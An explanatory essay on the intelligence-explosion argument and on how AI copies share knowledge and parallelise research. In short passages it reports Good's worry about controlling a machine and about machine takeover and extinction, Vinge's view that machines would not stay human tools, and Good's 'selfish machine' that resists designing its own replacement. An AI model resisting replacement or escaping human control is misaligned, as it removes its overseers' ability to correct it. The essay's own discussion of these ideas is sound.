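# The intelligence-explosion argument: machines that share knowledge, redesign themselves and outrun human understanding

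## What does the argument say, and who first made it?

According to the intelligence-explosion argument, machines that matched people at designing technology could help design their own successors. The successors could do the same work better, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) might speed up until years' worth of it took months or less. Writers call this acceleration an *intelligence explosion*, and they call the loop behind it, in which AI systems do work that yields better AI systems, *recursive self-improvement*. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil developed it at greater length in 2005 and added that people relying on their own brains would no longer be able to follow what the machines were doing.

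That addition is a separate claim. Machines could improve very quickly and still explain every advance clearly enough for people to follow, or they could improve at an ordinary pace until their designs were too intricate for any person to grasp. Evidence of acceleration is therefore not evidence that understanding will fail, although many statements of the argument combine the two claims.

### Good's machine that designs machines

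Good worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and in December 1958 he lectured on artificial brains at IBM. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version of that lecture, is mostly about the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would recognise shapes without exact programming. At the end, Good considered what would happen if such work succeeded. He wrote that once somebody has a machine that is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" will then clearly occur, he wrote; people will hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. He thought the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important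 to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to be sudden, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a very short time. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

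Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how an intelligence explosion might come about. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good also expected such machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members rely on slow speech. A note to the chapter cites both the IBM report and a 1951 page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for the idea of explosive development, so the idea may be older than both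 the report and the chapter.

The same chapter contains some early doubts. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a limit, though he thought this unlikely. One of the volume's editors added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

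Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

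Good left a step unstated. A machine that surpasses people at design can produce better machines than people could. If the first ultraintelligent machine is about the best that people can build, then its designs should be better than it is. This accounts for one round of improvement, but an explosion requires the gain to repeat and the rounds to come quickly. Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing for those two points, and much of the later dispute is about filling that gap.

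Good argued that machines would not stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build that machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. The figure was a guess, because nobody in 1965 had a machine from which to measure how ability grows with cost.

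The famous passage ends with a condition that many quotations omit. Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*: the machine will be the last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was assuming that people would have to learn the method of control from the machine itself, and they could trust its advice only if it were already docile. He later lost his optimism about the outcome, though he still expected machines to surpass people. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by machines.

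### Turing's warning and Vinge's singularity

Turing voiced the underlying worry before Good's lecture. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Turing expected the species to feel "greatly humbled" even if people could still switch the power off at strategic moments. His warning did not include machines designing other machines, and Good contributed that cycle of redesign.

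Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added an idea missing from Good's passage, that the intervals between generations of intelligence would shrink. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world. AI was one of four possible routes he described. The others were computer networks that "wake up", people joining themselves closely to computers, and biologists improving the human brain. He did not expect Good's machine to be docile, and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

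In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain after about 13 to 30 years, and in 1962 his guess was 1978. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge quotes. All of these dates passed without such a machine. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and at the end of 2026 that window is still open. A missed date is evidence that the forecaster misjudged how hard the first such machine would be to build, but it has little bearing on what would happen afterwards.

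### Kurzweil's five steps

Kurzweil's version appears in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), reprints Good's passage, though without the condition about docility, and sets out more than thirty principles. Many of them concern nanotechnology, virtual reality or the distant future of the universe. Those that carry the argument about machines come down to five steps:

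1. Machines match human ability to design and engineer technology.
2. They combine that ability with the strengths of computers: speed, exact memory and fast sharing of knowledge.
3. They can read their own design and change it.
4. Each round of redesign comes sooner than the last.
5. Unaided people cannot follow the cycle.

For step 1, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to have the hardware needed to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

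Step 2 explains why a machine that matched human intelligence would soon surpass it. Kurzweil listed the advantages of what he called *nonbiological intelligence*, meaning intelligence that runs on machines rather than in living brains. A machine can recall billions of facts exactly and, once it has mastered a skill, repeat it at high speed without tiring. Its signals travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, which is three million times as fast as the roughly 100 metres per second of signals in a mammal's brain. That ratio compares only signal speeds, and faster signals do not by themselves make a machine a better designer, or even a proportionally faster one. Kurzweil gave more weight to a point Good had noted in 1962, that machines can pass on what they know far faster than people can through language. They can also pool their resources, so that a million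 machines join into one and then separate again.

In step 3 the machines use their engineering skill to redesign themselves. The Kurzweil Library chapter describes them as able to access and change their own source code, the written instructions that make up a program. People have begun to change their own biology through genetic engineering, but slowly and within narrow limits. Unlike a brain, a program doesn't have to fit inside a skull or work with the cells that evolution produced.

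Kurzweil supported step 4 by imagining 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, so that a calendar year would be like a millennium to them. He argued that their first inventions would include ways to become even more intelligent and think even faster. Once they reached a million times human intelligence and speed, an hour would bring a century of progress, since a million hours is about 114 years. This calculation uses only the scientists' speed, not their number or greater intelligence. It also assumes that progress keeps pace with thought. If a scientist who thinks a million times faster has to wait for an experiment that runs at its old speed, the hour yields much less than a century of progress.

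He also supported step 4 with a formula for the historical acceleration of technology, in which the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. The formula extends a past trend rather than describing a mechanism, as the thought experiment does, so a person could accept either one and reject the other.

### Why "unaided", and why the growth stays finite

Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity by the last step. In *singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about his book, he explained that the Singularity arrives when technical progress becomes so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He set the date at 2045.

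The qualification matters because Kurzweil did not expect most people to remain unenhanced. He foresaw nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, working among the neurons of the brain and extending its powers. He expected nonbiological intelligence to double in capability each year while biological intelligence stayed fixed, so that by the 2030s most human thinking would run on machines. People who merged with the technology would understand what it did. Kurzweil also used the merger to answer critics who argued that technological change cannot keep accelerating because it would become too fast for people to follow. He replied that the shift to nonbiological intelligence removes this human limit.

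In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both the date and the merger, and predicted that people will enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt. This requires the technology for joining brains to computers to mature before machines begin to redesign themselves rapidly. Otherwise, everyone will be unaided when the cycle starts, and step 5 will apply to all of humanity.

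The word "singularity" can also mislead, because in mathematics it can mean a point at which a quantity grows without limit. Kurzweil's chapter gives the example of *y* = 1/*x*, where *y* is 10 when *x* is 0.1, 1,000 when *x* is 0.001, and has no upper bound as *x* approaches zero. Kurzweil expected technology to follow "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself increases exponentially. Such growth is very steep but finite on every date, whereas growth shaped like 1/*x* would become infinite on a definite date. To people without enhancement, the change would still look like a break in history. In the sequel, Kurzweil calls "singularity" a metaphor for the inability of present-day minds to comprehend such a radical change.

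### From models of the brain to models trained on data

Kurzweil expected to reach step 1 by studying the brain. Scanners would become precise enough to show how each region works, and researchers would turn what they learned into software. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred, and he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers instead built today's leading AI systems by training them on very large collections of data, without first decoding the brain. Kurzweil himself credits new algorithms and "big data" with AI's recent breakthroughs. Good came closer in 1965, when he thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In 1959 he had already remarked that it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.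 The change of method does not undermine the five steps, since step 1 requires only that machines match people, but it means that the machines in question are systems trained on data rather than software models of the brain.

An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question in English, and calculates an output, such as the text of an answer. The output depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A large modern model has billions of them. The simplest perceptron in Good's 1959 report has a primitive form of weights. Each unit counts its active positive inputs, subtracts its active negative ones and multiplies the result by a stored number, *v*. With five positive inputs, two negative inputs and a *v* of 2, the output is 6. If the experimenter approves of the machine's response, a signal raises *v*, perhaps to 3. The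 same inputs now give 9, so the unit has more influence on the next response.

*Training* sets a model's weights. A training program gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. For a language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, the examples are at first mostly passages of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. *Inference* is running the finished model to calculate answers to new inputs, without changing the weights. Training, inference and researchers' experiments with new ideas all use *compute*, the computing power that chips supply. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among the three.

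For step 3, Kurzweil imagined a machine that improves itself by reading and rewriting its source code. But the code that runs a modern model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and most of what the model has learned is in its weights, which no programmer wrote.

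## Why would it matter that machines can share knowledge at electronic speed?

Kurzweil called fast sharing of knowledge "perhaps most important" among the advantages that machines have over brains. He liked to explain it with speech recognition, for which he had developed an early commercial product. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he recalled spending years teaching one set of computers to understand speech, correcting their errors as one would a child's. A personal computer can load the patterns those computers learned and recognise speech at once, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

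People cannot share knowledge at electronic speed because of how the brain stores it. Kurzweil's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, in Scientific American, gives the example of learning French. A person's knowledge of French consists of patterns of connections among neurons and concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between them, and nobody can read those patterns out of one head and install them in another. His 2006 article in The Futurist, *Reinventing humanity*, adds that language is people's only means of exchanging these patterns, and that it is slow. A speaker has to put a skill into sentences, and the listener then has to rebuild the skill through practice.

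Fast sharing matters to the intelligence-explosion argument because each round of improvement builds on earlier ones. Suppose one machine finds a better way to train AI models. If thousands of other machines can copy that ability directly, without spending time studying the method, they can all start the next round from the best result so far. Fast sharing removes the delay between rounds, but it does not produce any discoveries by itself.

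### Hinton's identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, applied the point to today's models by contrasting two kinds of hardware in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). Digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise manufacture, but they can run exactly the same model on different machines. He called such a model immortal because it can outlast any machine it runs on. Low-power analog hardware would learn, as brains do, to exploit the peculiarities of its own circuits, so what it learned would suit only those circuits. A connection in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in another's, so even a perfect scan would not produce a set of connection strengths that a second person could adopt.

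Hinton described a further consequence in a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. Many copies of one network can train on different parts of the data and pool what they have learned by averaging their weights. He said this makes them "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information, and he offered it as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Unlike Kurzweil's speech example, in which one machine learns and the others receive the result, Hinton's has many copies learning at once, so the pooled model can draw on more experience than any single copy has had. Pooling helps only if the copies have trained on different data.

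Knowledge can also pass between AI systems in ways other than copying and averaging. Developers can train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, and running systems can send each other messages. The amount of knowledge transferred varies greatly by method.

### Copying all the weights

To copy a model, an engineer sends its file of weights to another computer and loads it into the same program. The second machine then performs the same calculations as the first, apart from small rounding differences between chips, so the copy keeps everything the model learned in training. But it replaces any model the second machine was running before. If a French-language model replaces a chess model, for example, the machine can now produce French but can no longer play chess. The file also omits any information the first model had only in its current conversation, which the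 engineer would have to copy separately.

A worked example gives an idea of the speed. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills a file of

10¹² weights × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

A link that carries 100 gigabits (10¹¹ bits) per second delivers the file in 160 seconds. Speech carries roughly 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues that CNRS describes in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. They recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, then multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which ranged from 5 to 8 bits. Fast-spoken languages such as Spanish carry less information per syllable than slower ones such as Vietnamese, so all of them came out at about the same rate. At that rate the file would take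 about 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 13,000 years.

The link is therefore about 2.6 billion times as fast as speech. Kurzweil gave a lower figure in the Peters interview, saying that computers can share knowledge at a million times the speed of human language. A million times 39 bits per second is 39 megabits per second, about the speed of an ordinary home internet connection. At that speed, the file would take just under five days to transfer.

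Both ratios overstate the gap, because a bit of speech and a bit of a file measure different things. In Coupé's study, one bit is the information needed to choose between two possible syllables, and a syllable that is easy to predict from the one before it adds little information. In a file, a bit is a stored binary digit, whether or not it affects the model's behavior. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the sequence of numbers in the file but not how the model behaves.

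*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) provides some evidence of how many transmitted bits may be unnecessary. In a simulation of training spread over several sites, sending each number in an update with 5 bits instead of 16 raised the final error on a small task by only about 0.4%. That test concerned updates rather than finished weights, and a threefold saving is small compared with a ratio of billions. The ratio needs a larger correction for what the recipient already knows. A file of weights contains all of the model's grammar and general knowledge each time someone sends it, whereas a speaker can leave out everything the listener knows, so
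"The bridge is closed" takes about a second to say and can change a driver's entire route.

Comparing results is fairer. If a person needs 20 years of upbringing and study to become a competent engineer, that is about four million times as long as the 160 seconds needed to send the file, close to the ratios that Kurzweil and Hinton gave. The comparison leaves out the one-time cost of training the original model. It also leaves out the chips each copy needs to run, which limit how many copies can work at once.

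### Averaging what many copies learn

Hinton's pooling is already a normal part of training. Developers usually train a large model in one data centre, where many chips work on different data and exchange their corrections after every step. A newer method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), lets copies in different places train alone for many steps between exchanges. In Reddy's simulation, one round goes as follows:

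1. A central hub and four sites start with the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site sends the hub the amount by which every weight has changed.
4. The hub averages the four changes, uses the average to update the shared model and sends the result back.

If a single weight starts at 0.50 and the four sites change it by +0.06, +0.02, +0.05 and −0.01, the average change is +0.03, and in the simplest version of the method the shared weight becomes 0.53. The same thing happens to every other weight, so each site receives some of the effect of data it never trained on. Nothing comparable happens when two people talk. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits in this way.

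Averaging loses some of what the copies have learned. In the example, the site that computed a change of +0.06 got half of it, and if two sites compute opposite changes of the same size, they cancel out. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that copies that train longer between exchanges drift further apart, and the average of their changes becomes a poorer guide to what closely coordinated training would have done.

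*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Two copies that exchanged corrections at every step reached 34.1. With DiLoCo, two copies reached 35.4 when they exchanged every 128 steps and 36.4 when they exchanged every 512. Four copies did slightly better with exchanges every 128 steps (33.3) than at every step (34.1), but they too did worse at 512 steps. Copies can apparently work alone for a while with little loss in performance, but not indefinitely.

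The copies also have to stay identical, which takes care. In one of Reddy's tests, the hub rounded its updates to 4 bits before sending them. The sites applied the rounded numbers while the hub applied the exact ones, so the models slowly diverged. The error was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. When the hub applied the same rounded numbers as the sites, the extra error disappeared. Reddy's network had only 22,000 weights, so the percentages may not carry over to large models. But the cause would be the same at any size, because an update calculated for one set of weights may not suit another.

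### Can separate models become one?

Kurzweil's million machines, able to join into one and separate again, would go further than pooling during training. The closest existing technique is *model merging*, in which engineers combine the weights of separately trained models. It works best on models that were fine-tuned, or trained further for some purpose, from the same starting point. *USA* (2026), a paper on distilling language agents, explains that such models tend to lie in a connected region where errors stay low. A blend of two of them can therefore still work. If the models began from different starting points, engineers first have to match the neurons in one to those in the other.

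Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how much merging achieves when nobody has prepared the models for it. They took four base models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, collected twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, and merged them with six different methods. Then they ran the results through sixteen standard benchmarks. The oldest and simplest method, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model from each version to find what fine-tuning changed, and adds all the changes back to the base:

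W_merged = W₀ + (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + … + (Wₙ − W₀)

Here W₀ stands for the base model's weights and W₁ to Wₙ for those of the fine-tuned versions. Only this method reliably produced a model better than the base and every version that went into it, but the average gain was generally below 1%. Hitit and colleagues note earlier work in which merged models kept much of each specialist's skill without exceeding it. Merging is therefore useful for collecting abilities in one model, but it has done much less to turn many partial experts into a better one.

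The gains from merging more models shrink quickly. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across several merging methods, the error falls towards a floor set by the size of the base model. The part above the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of models merged. Merging ten models therefore removes about nine tenths of the error that merging can remove, and adding a million more could remove only the last tenth. Kurzweil's million machines would gain little from being merged this way. A better method may exist, but in Hitit and colleagues' tests the more elaborate ones did not beat simple addition.

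### Teaching one model with another's answers

Distillation works even if the two models' weights don't match. A developer collects the answers that the first model, the teacher, gives to many prompts, then trains the second model, the student, to produce the same answers. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from those as well. For example, a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8% after the words "The capital of Australia is". A student trained to match both numbers learns the right answer and something about which wrong answer is most plausible. In on-policy distillation, which *USA* tries to improve, the student produces its own attempts and the developer uses the teacher's judgements to correct them, so the training covers the student's mistakes.

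Because only outputs pass between the models, the student can be smaller than the teacher or have a completely different design. Distillation can therefore transfer abilities between machines that could never average their weights. But it transfers only what the prompts bring out, so if no prompt touches on medieval law, the student learns little about it from the teacher. A student with too few weights also cannot match the teacher, however many examples it gets.

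Developers can also combine these channels. Hitit and colleagues cite work by Awasthy and colleagues, who merged models trained for different objectives and used the merged model to teach a student model. The student still has to be trained, which takes far longer than sending it the examples. Of the ways machines share knowledge, distillation is the most like human schooling, but it is faster, and developers have to do it only once for each new design because they can then copy the student.

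### Messages between running agents

An AI *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Agents that work together mostly share what they find by writing to one another. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) states that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language. The sending agent computes a large internal state as it reads its material, then writes a summary one word fragment at a time. The receiving agent reads the summary and computes its own internal state. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, call the text a "lossy projection" of what the sender had computed, since anything the sender leaves out never reaches the receiver.

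A shared memory, such as a folder of notes that all the agents can open, has the same limits, although it lets an agent read a message long after another wrote it. The receiver's weights don't change in either case, so the agent benefits from the text only while it is in the agent's context. Text has the advantage that people and models from any developer can read it.

Researchers are trying to let models exchange their internal states directly. Most of this work uses the *key-value cache*, a store of numbers that a model builds up as it reads and consults as it writes. When one model passes its cache to another, it doesn't have to write a message and the other doesn't have to read one. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) found direct transfer 8.5 times as fast as text in early experiments. With the method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026), the receiver began its answer up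 to 12.2 times sooner. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of a million. These methods also transfer only what a model has just read, whereas copying its weights transfers everything it learned in training.

It is less clear that the internal route carries more knowledge than text does. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), the internal route gave better results than text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 model pairs when the receiver had not seen the sender's material. But Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which the internal route matched text but never did better. They also cite an audit by Zhang and Emu, who found that agents can appear to communicate through such a route even when it carries little information.

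Deng and colleagues' experiment helps explain why the results vary. One copy of a small model read a passage containing the answer to a question, and a second copy read the passage with the answer blanked out. Alone, the second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.5% when it could read the full passage. When the researchers replaced entries in its cache with the most similar ones the same model had produced on other texts, it got none right. A number that is almost correct can still direct the model's attention to the wrong word. Transfer succeeded when the second copy kept its own cache and also used the first copy's. After a little training of the parts that access the first copy's cache, it did as well as if it had read the full passage.

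That success involved two copies of one model. When the sender came from a different family of models, every arrangement that Deng and colleagues tried did no better than no transfer at all. They had linked the two families with a fixed mathematical projection, so a better translator might do more, and *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) reports a method that does translate caches across families. If each translator works in only one direction between a single pair of models, ten models need 90 translators and a hundred need 9,900. Machines in general have no common internal language, and in all of this research, as in merging, closely related models share most easily, which supports Hinton's emphasis on identical copies.

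### Learning after deployment

In the *Scientific American* article, Kurzweil wrote that quick downloading would let machines immediately share what they learn with billions of others. This requires machines that keep learning while they work, but most agents in current use do not, at least in their weights. Deng and colleagues describe today's multi-agent systems as built from *frozen* models, whose weights stay fixed. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon discovering why a company's software keeps failing. It can write down the cause, and other agents can read the note within seconds. But the model is no better at finding such faults than before, and without the note it would have to work out the cause again.

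To get the lesson into the weights, a developer has to collect records of the work, train a new version on them and distribute it. Copying the new version is fast, so almost all of the delay comes from training and pre-release checks. Training every deployed copy continuously would avoid the wait for a new version, but new training can damage older abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Copies that learn from different users would also diverge, making them harder to recombine.

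Machines therefore have some of the abilities Kurzweil listed more fully than others. Loading a learned skill onto another machine is routine, and copies pool their learning throughout training. Machines can join and separate at will only in the weak sense that models can be merged, and they can immediately share lessons from daily work only through text and experimental exchanges of caches. Kurzweil also expected machines eventually to download skills from people. They have learned a great deal from what people have written and recorded, but nobody can download a skill such as piano playing from a person's brain.

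### Do writing and the internet already give people fast sharing?

A sceptic could object that people solved the problem of sharing knowledge long ago. Writing lets one person teach millions, and the internet can deliver a published discovery to laboratories around the world within seconds. On this view, machines that share knowledge quickly are only catching up with people.

The objection leaves out the time it takes to absorb knowledge after it arrives. A book of 100,000 words is about five million bits, which the link in the earlier example could send in about 50 millionths of a second. A person reading 250 words a minute would then need almost seven hours to read it, and a faster link would not shorten that time. Reading a book on surgery is also not enough to make someone a surgeon. Kurzweil likewise wrote in 2005, in the chapter that The Kurzweil Library reprints, that the brain's capacity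 for processing new information is extremely limited compared with the growth of human knowledge. Copying a model's weights avoids this slow step because the original model has already learned the material.

The objection has more force against the other channels. A student model has to train before it benefits from a teacher's answers. Agents that exchange notes read much faster than people do, but a person who studies a report may remember it for years, while a model whose weights are frozen needs to be given the report again. People also divide work so that each of them has less to learn, which is why a hospital can run well even though its surgeons could not do the anaesthetists' job. Machines therefore have the greatest advantage where information is plentiful but skilled workers are scarce. A laboratory that lacks experts in some method may need years to train them, whereas one that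 relies on AI can start another copy of its best model within minutes if it has the chips to run it.

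## How much more research would many copies get done?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. For a company with 5,000 researchers, that would be 4,000 times as many. If output grew in proportion, the copies would do a year of the human researchers' work in about two hours. Both the estimate and the assumption of proportional growth need examining.

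### From tokens to researchers

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's working day:

10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers.

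The first figure is roughly what OpenAI could generate with the chips it uses for inference. The second comes from Wijk and colleagues, who found that models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. They started from about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted them into workers in two ways. One used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The other used the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million.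 Combining the two produced a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000, still ten times the roughly 10,000 people that Epoch AI thought all the frontier laboratories employed together.

Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems with expert-level research ability will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much compute for a day's work, the estimate of 20 million would fall to 200,000. The calculation also assigns every inference chip to research, leaving none to serve customers, and omits the compute needed for the researchers' experiments. Its token count measures how much a model writes, not the quality of the work.

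But the supply of chips is growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6 times. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used projected shipments of memory chips from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many agents the industry's new hardware could run. Working nights and weekends, agents based on the most capable models could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye caution that they are counting hours, and that the quality of agents' work varies.

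### Why output may not keep pace

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that extra researchers, human or machine, help only to the extent that they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results. He contrasts research with a factory, which can at least double its output by doubling its workers, machines and land, whereas a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

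Suppose 1,000 ideas look equally promising and each of 1,000 copies picks one at random. On average they will try only about 632 different ideas, because many will pick the same one. Identical copies could do worse, since a model given the same information tends to favour the same few ideas. A shared list on which each copy claims an idea would prevent most of this duplication, but once every good idea is claimed, further copies have to work on poorer ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar decline, in which a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first share out the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving work that benefits less from adding more researchers.

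Some steps also have to wait for others. Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so beyond a certain point extra chips can start more experiments but cannot finish any one of them sooner. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest perfectly, the job becomes faster by a factor of

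1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If a project would take one worker 100 days and a tenth of the work is sequential, ten workers sharing the rest would need 19 days, and a million would still need at least ten days. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are inherently sequential. Adding more copies would not shorten sequential steps, though copies that think faster would shorten the steps that consist of thinking.

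Coordination takes effort too. A million researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects that when machines take over from people, the number of researchers who can usefully work together will make a large one-time jump, because copies of a model start out with the same knowledge. He adds that the number would still be finite.

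Identical copies also share blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If 101 people vote on yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make their mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single voter. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, because networks are easier to alter than brains, but he regards their present uniformity as a severe limitation.

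### A ceiling that can rise

Growth models usually represent these losses with a single exponent, λ, under which each doubling of the researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. He proposes a second input, *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. How much research gets done then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

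The consequences for an intelligence explosion depend on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the usual models still hold. If it lags behind them but improves faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, partly because individual AI researchers can also become more capable.

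More copies also cannot do a task that is beyond all of them. In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), machines can do a share α of research tasks and *L* people do the rest. However abundant compute becomes, total research cannot exceed

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. With α at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, the most that any number of copies can achieve is 100 times what the people would achieve alone. Raising α to 0.99 lifts the ceiling to 10,000 times. The formula applies only while people are still needed for some tasks, whereas the estimate of 20 million assumes machines with expert-level ability. Until then, a better model could be worth more than a larger number of the current one.

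Researchers have barely measured any of these limits for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the link between AI capability and research effort the hardest to measure of its three main quantities. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

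### Teams of agents against single agents

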